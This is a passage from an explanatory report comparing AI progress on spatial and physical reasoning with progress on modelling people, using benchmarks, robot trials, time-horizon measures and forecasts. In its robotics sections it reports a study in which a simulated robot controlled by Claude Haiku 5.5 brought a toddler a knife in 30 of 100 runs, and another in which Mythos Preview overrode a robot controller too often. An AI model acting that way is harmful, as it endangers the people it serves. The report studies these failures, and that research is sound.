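| VSI-Bench | Sizes, distances and routes in indoor video | 28.6 | 55.0 | 79.2 | 52 |
| OmniSpatial | Viewpoints, geometry and hypothetical changes | 25.0 | 59.9 | 92.6 | 52 |
| SpatialViz | Rotating, folding and moving shapes | 25.1 | 51.3 | 82.5 | 46 |
| MindCube | Scenes from other viewpoints | 32.4 | 56.3 | 94.6 | 39 |
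| STARE | Transforming flat and solid shapes | 34.8 | 54.6 | 96.5 | 32 |
| MMSI | Combining several images of a scene | 25.0 | 41.8 | 97.2 | 23 |

GPT-5 scored highest among the models on every test in the table except MindCube, where xAI's Grok 4 led with 63.6. GPT-5 nearly matched people on SITE, but people did unusually badly on that test.

The differences between skills are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 was about as good as people at estimating sizes and at saying how objects in a single picture relate to one another. Its reasoning shows that it estimated sizes by identifying the objects in the picture and recalling how big such things usually are. A model that knows the usual height of a door can judge the height of a room without much geometry. This fits the tests that covered both people and things, where models did best when they could answer by recognizing something familiar.

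Recall helps less when the model has never seen the layout. On MMSI's viewpoint questions, the best model trailed people by as much as 80 percentage points. On VSI-Bench, the gap reached 68 points in tasks such as planning a route or remembering the order in which things appeared. Models could rotate flat shapes fairly well, but the best score for rotating solid ones was about 46 points lower, and GPT-5 did worse than guessing on the solid ones. It also failed to work out how a flat pattern folds into a cube. In a stack of blocks, it counted the visible ones but did not infer that others must be hidden behind or beneath them.

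### Joining many views into one map

A person who has walked round a flat can usually point to the kitchen from the bedroom. *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do something similar. Its 2,762 questions are about first-person videos that explore simulated homes and other indoor scenes. In some questions, the model sees a picture from a spot the video never passed through and has to give the direction or distance to an object that is out of view. In others, it has to mark a position on a floor plan or choose the plan that matches the place.

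Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.7, the highest of 22 models, while people scored 79.1. People fell well short of 100 partly because many questions asked for a precise angle or distance. Most of the open-weight models scored between 20 and 30, often close to chance.

To find the cause, the researchers made a second version with otherwise identical questions, but with the object visible in the new picture, so the model no longer had to remember the video. Commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro scored up to 39 points higher on this version. They could judge directions and distances well enough within one picture, and their main trouble was combining many pictures into a single layout. The open models did not improve consistently on the easier version, so they struggled with individual pictures too.

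Ana needs this ability to load the van. To decide what goes in first, she has to keep in mind the sofa upstairs, the fridge in the kitchen and the space behind the driver's seat, though she never sees all three at once.

### What targeted training changed

The same team generated extra training questions with the same software and used them to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its score on GST-Bench rose from 25.9 to 53.5, higher than any commercial model that had not had this training. The gain closed about half of the small model's gap to people:

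(53.5 − 25.9) ÷ (79.1 − 25.9) = 52 per cent.

The test used different homes from the training set, so the model could not have memorized the floor plans. It may still have benefited from being familiar with the types of question and the simulator's look, so a real flat would be a stricter test.

SenseTime, the Chinese company where most of Cai's team work, tried this on a much larger scale in late 2025. It trained the SenseNova-SI family of models on eight million examples chosen to cover a range of spatial skills. SenseNova-SI scored 68.7 on VSI-Bench, compared with GPT-5's 55.0, and 85.6 on MindCube, where GPT-5 scored 56.3. But on MMSI it scored 43.3, hardly better than GPT-5's 41.8 and less than half the human score.

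Large gaps on particular spatial tests can close quickly when developers train for them, so vision-language models are probably capable of such reasoning in principle. But if the training had given the models a general grasp of space, their MMSI score should have risen much more. From eight million examples, they seem to have learned a good deal about some kinds of question but little about how to combine unfamiliar views.

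### Predicting what objects will do

Most spatial tests use still scenes. To test intuitive physics, researchers often use a method borrowed from studies of infants. They show a model two nearly identical videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and the model passes if it picks out the impossible one. In the impossible video, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen drops. On IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark from Meta based on this method, most models did no better than chance, while people were almost always right.

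Models that generate video offer another kind of evidence, since a realistic clip of a falling glass has to show it falling at the right speed and breaking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judges that some of these models are beginning to learn how the physical world works and no longer just produce realistic-looking pictures. Realistic footage is weak evidence of this, because a model could reproduce the look of breaking glass from thousands of similar clips and still be wrong about how an unusual object behaves.

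A third approach is to have a model control something that moves. For *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues invented a pinball-like game, TwinFlipper, so that no model could have seen it in training. The player works a set of flippers and scores by keeping the ball in the air, which rewards gentle, controlled bounces over hard hits. They also used older problems, such as balancing a pendulum. In one condition the model chose each force itself, and in another it wrote a program to do so.

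Newer models did better overall, but their first attempts were mostly no better than those of older models. Their advantage came from later attempts, after they had seen what went wrong and changed their programs. If they had become better at predicting how a ball bounces, their first attempts should have improved too. Claude Mythos Preview was a partial exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already sound. The results suggest that the other models had become better at learning from failure, which helps only when a task can be tried again.

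### What robots could do at the start of 2026

A robot must also carry out its plan physically, and a correct plan is useless if the robot drops the object it is carrying. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most of the arms in today's factories. The grades run from early research, where robots have shown only fragments of a task, to production, where they do it commercially and reliably.

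| Task | Stage | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books and bags of sweets at close to human speed |
| Underwater inspection | Production | Small submarines inspect places that would otherwise need divers |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones serve small zones in a few cities |
| Taking a person through a large building | Pilot | Wheelchairs carry airport passengers between floors, possibly on fixed routes |
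| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | A humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | One company's robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | A robot makes beds and puts things away in unfamiliar homes, often after several tries |
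| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none does the whole job |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | A humanoid pours water on leaves and on the floor |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Robots carry bags, but none has closed one |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | Robots turn keys and put earphones in a case, with no evidence that they can manage new ones |
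| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits | Robots use ports on the outside, but none has tried a cramped interior |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions one type of plank while a person does the screwing |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots grill meat that people have already cut, but cannot build on this to learn new recipes |

The successes all came in settings that are orderly or where small errors matter less. A company can design a warehouse around its robots. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but one that is 10 centimetres off when reaching for a glass will miss it or knock it over.

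Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one job in one setting. Homes change constantly, so a household robot needs to handle changes such as a different set of pans without being retrained. Laundry and tidying are partial exceptions. A model from the company Physical Intelligence folded 50 items that were new to it, in a home that was also new to it.

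Speed matters less. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work longer hours. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day can be up to 2.5 times slower than a person and still do as much as that person does in an eight-hour shift. Most robots were slower than that, so longer hours alone would not make up the difference in a factory. At home, it may not matter if a robot takes all afternoon to fold the laundry while everyone is out.

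On a broader measure from the spring, robots still failed about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), a news account of Stanford's AI Index.

### From the warehouse to the car factory

Some of these grades now look out of date. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new robot model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable yet. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo 2 on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job. The robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics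 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026).

The trial moved a humanoid from the laboratory to a real factory, but the robot was less reliable than warehouse picking already is. Rivière and Denain put the success rate of warehouse picking above 99 per cent, so the humanoid failed at least four times as often. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the humanoid's success rate is based on or whether the robot kept pace with the line.

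In broader laboratory tests, covering more than 200 tasks, the model's success rates were between 30 and 100 per cent higher than its predecessor's in relative terms, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, lists some of the results. Success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0 to 93 per cent, at taking down a hanging cup and placing it on a table from 29 to 75 per cent, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 per cent.

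### General-purpose models at the controls

More surprisingly, models built for text, images and code began to control robots themselves in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

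OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied sharply by task. GPT-6.2 Astra always managed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus and fit a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal on every attempt at the navigation task. But in 90 attempts, the models got only five dishes in total into the dishwasher rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any items in the washing machine.

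To use the abacus, the robot has to do a sum and move a few rigid beads precisely. A shirt changes shape as soon as the robot touches it, so a plan made beforehand quickly goes out of date. This difference between rigid and soft objects probably explains more of the results than how much thought each task takes, since putting clothes in a drum requires no arithmetic.

Models score lower on real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an index that combines many benchmarks. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. But the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark that uses real robots, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

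General-purpose models seem to lead more because of their planning than their dexterity. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest from the same autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3 per cent overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0. They and two other general-purpose models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and spatial understanding, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four lost to a specialized model on tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

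These results suggest that GPT-5's scores, and even Gemini 3 Pro's, may no longer reflect the current level of spatial reasoning. A model that can find a shelf in an unfamiliar room and fit a part onto a cart must be working out much of the layout from its camera. But none of these contests included a human baseline, so beating robot models in them doesn't show that a model matches people at spatial understanding. The evidence best supports the view that the leading models are now well ahead of where the 2025 tests put them, by an unknown amount, and are still unreliable at tasks most adults find easy.

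### Which failures come from reasoning?

If a sentence of advice fixes a robot's failure, the robot could already make the movements it needed. In RoboColiseum, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model had either lacked this piece of everyday knowledge or not used it, much like the models in SimpleToM that needed a reminder of what Mary knew.

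Berman and colleagues applied this approach more widely, testing Claude models up to Mythos Preview and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one set of tests, the models moved a robot arm step by step in a simulated kitchen, and none completed more than 5.5 per cent of the tasks. The researchers then provided a cursor that a model could place on the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. The arm and the way of commanding it stayed the same, so much of the problem had been knowing exactly where things were.

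The same was true of a four-legged robot that handled its own walking while a language model steered. A compass reading helped every model, but overlaying distances on the picture as colours did not, even though the overlay contained more information. The models mainly struggled to keep track of where the robot was and which way it faced, which is another form of the heading error in the kettle question.

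This had visible consequences on a real robot, which no model managed to steer once round the office corridors. Some missed a turning, and others treated the robot as well inside a corridor it had not yet entered. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead but concluded that it was safely to the left of a mark at the centre of the picture. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

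Poor visual perception explains less of this than it used to. When Berman and colleagues replaced the pictures with detailed written descriptions, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

Memory also affects how well models act. In RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In the two layouts where it failed, it picked up the block but then kept repeating a movement that did not work.

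Models with good judgement can also act badly when they misread a scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a home. But the model knew the same things about toddlers in both tests, and the difference was that with the robot it had to work out for itself what was in front of it.

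### Which come from control, touch, speed or hardware?

Balance is the clearest case of a control failure. A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to stay upright, but the language models in Berman's tests took two and a half to five seconds to produce one. The researchers removed the time pressure by pausing the simulation while each model decided. Even then, and even when the models wrote control programs instead, none of them got a fallen humanoid to stand up, so faster models would not have been enough. Coordinating 29 joints against gravity seems to be a separate skill, which engineers can supply by adding a controller trained for it.

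Such a controller may do better without a language model supervising it. On familiar kitchen tasks, every pairing of a language model with a robot model did worse than the robot model alone. Mythos Preview overruled the robot model too often, and its reasoning got in the way when a practised movement would have been enough. Reasoning did help in unfamiliar situations. On three new tasks that the robot model could never complete alone, Mythos Preview's corrections led to success in a significant share of attempts.

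Touch has mattered less than roboticists expected. The designer of a set of "Robot Olympics" challenges chose tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter because they seemed to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras alone, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company added more demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. But success across these challenges averaged only about 52 per cent, so touch might still make such work more reliable.

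Robots can be slow partly because they spend much of their time correcting small errors. When RoboColiseum removed the feedback a model gets on how far a movement has strayed from the one it intended, the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33, and success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent. A more accurate robot would therefore finish sooner, even if it moved no faster.

Hardware sets some limits that a better model can't remove. Rivière and Denain describe a rubbish-collecting robot that cannot tie a bag because it has only one arm, and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. But if the robots stayed the same and only the model controlling them changed, hardware can't explain why they went from never closing the toolbox lid to closing it 93 per cent of the time.

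The dishwasher and the washing machine are harder to classify. A humanoid from the company Figure had loaded plates and glasses by February 2026, which shows that suitable hardware and training exist for at least some dishes. A general-purpose model controlled the simulated humanoid, which had different hands. It may have misjudged where the rack was, or located it correctly and let the plate slip. Giving the models the exact position of every dish and slot would separate the two explanations. If the plates still ended up on the floor, the problem would be control, and the score of five dishes in 90 attempts would understate the models' physical reasoning.

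## Which side is improving faster, and what have forecasters expected?

Five dishes in 90 attempts is a poor score, but we can't predict from it how much better the next model will do. To compare rates of progress, researchers need a scale that works for very different tasks. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people to complete.

### How the time horizon works

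METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length multiplies a model's odds of failure by the same factor, which averaged about 1.8 on METR's own tasks. If a task takes people *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, then

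odds of failure = 1.8^log₂(*t* ÷ *h*).

A model with a horizon of two hours has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task. Its chance falls to about 36 per cent on a four-hour task and about 24 per cent on an eight-hour task.

Success rates vary more among tasks of similar length than the fitted curve implies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

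### From software to self-driving

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so screen use was about two years behind. Part of that gap looks spatial, because in a sample of failures on one of the screen-based benchmarks, more than three-quarters involved clicking in the wrong place even though the models had planned the steps accurately.

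Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. It used reports that Tesla owners submitted to a website, converted distances into times at assumed speeds, and accounted for the irregular intervals between takeovers. If drivers take over once every 60 minutes on average, for example, the car has an even chance of driving for 60 × ln 2, or about 42 minutes, without a takeover.

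This trend describes one company's product, and METR thinks a competitor, Waymo, is probably far ahead. Owners may also turn the software on only where they expect it to work well. Driving is an imperfect measure of physical reasoning because it also involves controlling the car and predicting what pedestrians and other drivers will do.

None of the nine benchmarks tests persuasion, negotiation or keeping track of what people believe. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks leave out most of the skills those jobs require. The study therefore gives no rate of improvement for social tasks, and its only rate for a partly physical task is slow and doubtful.

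### Five years at two speeds

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in horizon length within a few years. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months doubles three times and becomes 8 times as long, while one that doubles every four months doubles 15 times and becomes 32,768 times as long.

Small errors in the doubling time change these figures greatly because they compound. METR estimated a doubling time of two to six months for the faster group. Over five years, doubling every six months multiplies the horizon by about 1,000, while doubling every two months multiplies it by about a billion. Fifteen doublings would turn a horizon of 100 minutes into about 27 years of full-time work, which researchers couldn't check because they can't time a person on a task that long.

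A larger multiple also doesn't always matter more. A car that needs its driver once every eight hours instead of once an hour has improved eightfold, but the driver still has to stay awake. The trend for screen-based tasks could also change, since METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether they would catch up or stall.

### What later measurements changed

The long-run trend for software has held up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, again gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

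The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an article by a METR researcher. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published new results based on longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

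Some of the new tasks depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble social modelling in that no program can check the answer. Fast progress in software is therefore weak evidence about how fast models are getting better at understanding people.

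### Could there be a time horizon for persuasion?

Measuring a social time horizon would require tasks of very different lengths, from settling a bill with a flatmate to negotiating a lease over several weeks. Researchers would have to time skilled people on each task, have the models deal with comparable people, and decide beforehand what counts as success.

Longer tasks would also have to be harder. METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than 28 per cent. On questions about videos, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent correctly when the video lasted less than two minutes and 67 per cent when it lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about long videos are not much harder than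 questions about short ones.

Persuasion probably has the same problem. One friend may agree within a minute to help Ana move house, while another still refuses after an hour. The second friend is harder to persuade because he dislikes lifting furniture, had other plans and owes Ana little. The extra 59 minutes are a result of that difficulty but a poor measure of it. The length of a conversation also depends on how long the listener is willing to stay.

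When people often fail at a task, METR can measure its length as the total time that one person after another would spend until somebody succeeded. Suppose each persuader talks to a similar listener for ten minutes, and one in 20 succeeds. The task then counts as 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 minutes long, although nobody spent more than ten minutes on it. If no one could persuade the listener, the task would count as infinitely long.

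The time a task takes people may be a better measure for negotiation, at least when there are many rounds and each offer depends on earlier ones. Hiring people to negotiate for weeks would be expensive, so researchers would be tempted to simulate the other side. But when Moore and colleagues hid the listener's views from o3, it did much better with people than with a simple program, so a time horizon measured on simulated people might not apply to real ones.

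The measure also has a weakness when applied to physical tasks. People take seconds to put a plate in a rack and much longer to do a page of algebra, but placing the plate is harder for a model controlling a robot.

### The same test on later models

The two abilities have no shared scale, so the best evidence about how fast each is improving comes from tests that researchers have given to successive models. Even these results are hard to compare. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, unlike temperature, where a degree Celsius always represents the same difference. A ten-point gain on one test may be a bigger improvement than a ten-point gain on another.

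The table shows how far the models trailed people, in percentage points, at two dates. The last column shows how much of the earlier gap had closed by the later date. GPT-5.5's FANToM score comes from the partial rerun in 2026, and SenseNova-SI was specially trained on spatial examples.

| Test | Side | Earlier gap | Later gap | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, strictest measure | Social | 75.2 (GPT-4, 2023) | 20.1 (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 73% |
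| CoreCognition, intuitive physics | Physical | 33 (GPT-4o, 2024) | 17 (o1, 2024) | 48% |
| CoreCognition, viewpoints | Physical | 49 (GPT-4o, 2024) | 37 (o1, 2024) | 24% |
| CoreCognition, hidden objects | Physical | 35 (GPT-4o, 2024) | 31 (o1, 2024) | 11% |
| MindCube | Physical | 31.0 (Grok 4, 2025) | 9.0 (SenseNova-SI, 2025) | 71% |
| VSI-Bench | Physical | 24.2 (GPT-5, 2025) | 10.5 (SenseNova-SI, 2025) | 57% |
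| MMSI | Physical | 55.4 (GPT-5, 2025) | 53.9 (SenseNova-SI, 2025) | 3% |

Closing 73 per cent of a gap in three years means closing about 36 per cent of what remains each year. Several of the physical gaps shrank by more than that in a single year, but others barely shrank. Progress varies far more among the physical tests than between them, as a group, and the social test. The results for the three tests at the bottom also come from models that a developer trained for spatial reasoning, and ordinary models may improve at a different rate.

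CoreCognition is the only one of these tests that covers both sides at both dates. On its ten physical abilities, counting viewpoint-taking as physical, GPT-4o trailed people by an average of about 17 points and o1 by about 13. On understanding intentions, GPT-4o led people by 3 points and o1 by 6. These gains are too similar to show which side is improving faster, especially on a test with so little social content. The social score also had less room to improve because it was closer to the top of the scale.

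Newer models do not always do better. On SimpleToM's questions about what a person will do next, GPT-5 scored about 20 points lower than o1-preview, a model from the year before. The gap probably reflects a difference in how readily the two models apply what they know, rather than a general decline in models' ability to predict behaviour, so a rate of improvement based on two models can be badly wrong.

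### Predicting what crowds and governments will do

Forecasting contests provide a longer series of results, though they test social modelling only loosely. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting systems with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

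| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The AI team fell further behind for the first year, then nearly caught up. The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. A forecaster who had extended the trend in mid-2025 would have got the direction wrong. The questions change every season, which may explain some of the swings.

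de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change. In 2025 de Neufville, a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament. Such questions often turn on what voters, ministers or companies will do. But a system can answer many of them from news reports and past frequencies, without modelling any particular person, so rapid progress here doesn't show that models have become equally quick to learn what Ben wants.

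There is no comparable series for persuasion. Models roughly tied with people in the studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined and clearly outperformed elite debaters in 2026, but the topics, formats and human persuaders had all changed. The gain from larger models measures progress per unit of computing power, not per year. On the physical side, the robot contests of autumn 2026 had no human baseline, so the series end with the models of 2025. The evidence does not establish that either side is improving faster overall.

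### Altman's forecast about persuasion

The best-known prediction about which ability will come first is from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In an October 2023 post, quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post gave no date for either ability and no standard for judging it.

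The first half had come true by May 2026 if beating elite debaters in typed conversations is enough, but it has not come true by Linch's broader standard, which includes building relationships and holding people's attention.

The phrase "well before" is harder to score. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, so superhuman persuasion, in a narrow sense, came only months before superhuman mathematics. If general intelligence also requires physical reasoning, such as working out how to load a dishwasher, AI is not yet superhuman at it, and the gap could still turn out to be long.

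Altman's forecast also leaves open whether AI will become superhuman at persuasion or at physical reasoning first, since both could happen before it becomes superhuman at general intelligence. People who cite his post as a prediction that AI will master modelling people before physical reasoning are reading too much into it.

### When experts expected AI to do particular jobs

Surveys come closer to a direct comparison because they cover individual tasks and occupations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* polled 2,778 AI researchers, and nearly all its questions were the same as in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. In the 2016 round, researchers expected machines to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027 and at working in retail by 2031.

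Both dates are still in the future, but they suggest that the researchers expected the more physical job to be automated a few years earlier. However, shop work includes stacking shelves as well as persuading customers, and truck drivers have to anticipate other people on the road. Each date also depends on the hardest part of the job, so a late date for retail could reflect the difficulty of stacking shelves.

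### Forecasts that have come due

Most of the forecasts that researchers can already score are about neither modelling people nor reasoning about the physical world. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey focused on the prospect of AI automating AI research. These forecasts are still useful for judging whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate AI progress.

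In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table also gives median forecasts of the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

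| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | Medians of experts, superforecasters and the public | Models reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
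| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes part of the error to how people read early scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, but it looks trivial. The same mistake is easy to make with robots. If the next models got ten dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, up from five dishes, their score would rise by less than 6 percentage points, but their success rate would double.

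Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect little effect on employment or economic output by now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons that Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Todd and Naam can both be right. Models may beat every forecast on tidy tasks and still have trouble with messy ones, and understanding a customer or loading a van is usually messy.

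The largest forecasting errors in the table are in mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer and reinforcement learning works best. Physical reasoning can also be checked automatically, because a simulator records exactly where the kettle is and whether the box fits. Finding out whether someone has changed their mind takes a conversation, and finding out whether the change lasts takes months. This difference gives some reason to expect the next surprise in physical reasoning, as does the jump in MindCube scores after targeted training. But self-driving also produces a clear signal every time a driver takes over, and Tesla's horizon still took 20 months to double.

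## Does evolution tell us which ability should be harder to build?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. If his explanation for it is right, an ability's evolutionary history offers a clue to how hard it will be for engineers to build.

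### Moravec's argument

The evolutionary argument is that older abilities should be harder to build. Natural selection had up to a billion years to improve seeing and moving, whereas Moravec believed abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old. People use skills refined for that long without conscious effort, so they assume the skills are simple, but engineers have to match all that refinement to reproduce them. They have much less to match with a recent skill such as arithmetic, however difficult it feels.

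Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put figures on this. The retina detects edges and movement at a rate that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second.

Moravec rated a person doing calculations at less than one instruction per second. On these figures, almost none of the brain's power goes into the arithmetic, and a cheap calculator is much faster. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec adds that clerical work is tiring mainly because a clerk must suppress so much other mental activity, such as noticing noise down the hall.

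### Are social skills old or new?

Moravec argued that abilities that evolved earlier should be harder to reproduce, but social modelling includes both old and recent abilities. Primates were competing and cooperating in groups long before there were humans, so noticing what a rival is looking at should be hard to reproduce. Language and the human form of theory of mind are recent, so they should be easier. Physical reasoning is also a mixture. Knowing that a hidden object still exists is an old ability, while planning how to load a van is a recent one.

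Moravec counted social interaction among the old skills. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers gradually flood. He put arithmetic and memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction on the high peaks with locomotion and hand-eye coordination. He expected the water to cover all the peaks by about the middle of this century. This picture gives no reason to expect AI to become good at modelling people before it becomes good at physical reasoning, or the reverse.

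In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) revises the argument and reaches a different conclusion. A skill's age alone doesn't show that evolution has refined it, because selection refines a skill only if doing it better brings a large advantage. Basic communication is old, but an animal gained little from communicating well when the rest of its species did it badly. Erdil therefore finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

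Erdil also suggests a rough way to tell which skills selection has refined. People should differ little in those skills, just as they differ little in how efficiently their bodies use energy. If the best people are far better at a skill than the typical person after the same amount of practice, selection has probably refined that skill less, and AI should master it sooner.

By this standard, persuasion should come early. The elite debaters in Hackenburg's experiments shifted opinions about 1.8 times as far as ordinary people did, although practice must explain part of that. Predicting where Sally will look for her marble should come late, because nearly every adult can do it. But GPT-4 matched adults on stories about beliefs before any model had beaten elite debaters. Either Erdil's rule fails here, or a model can answer questions about such stories without the ability that people use in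 everyday life.

### The case that other minds were the hard problem

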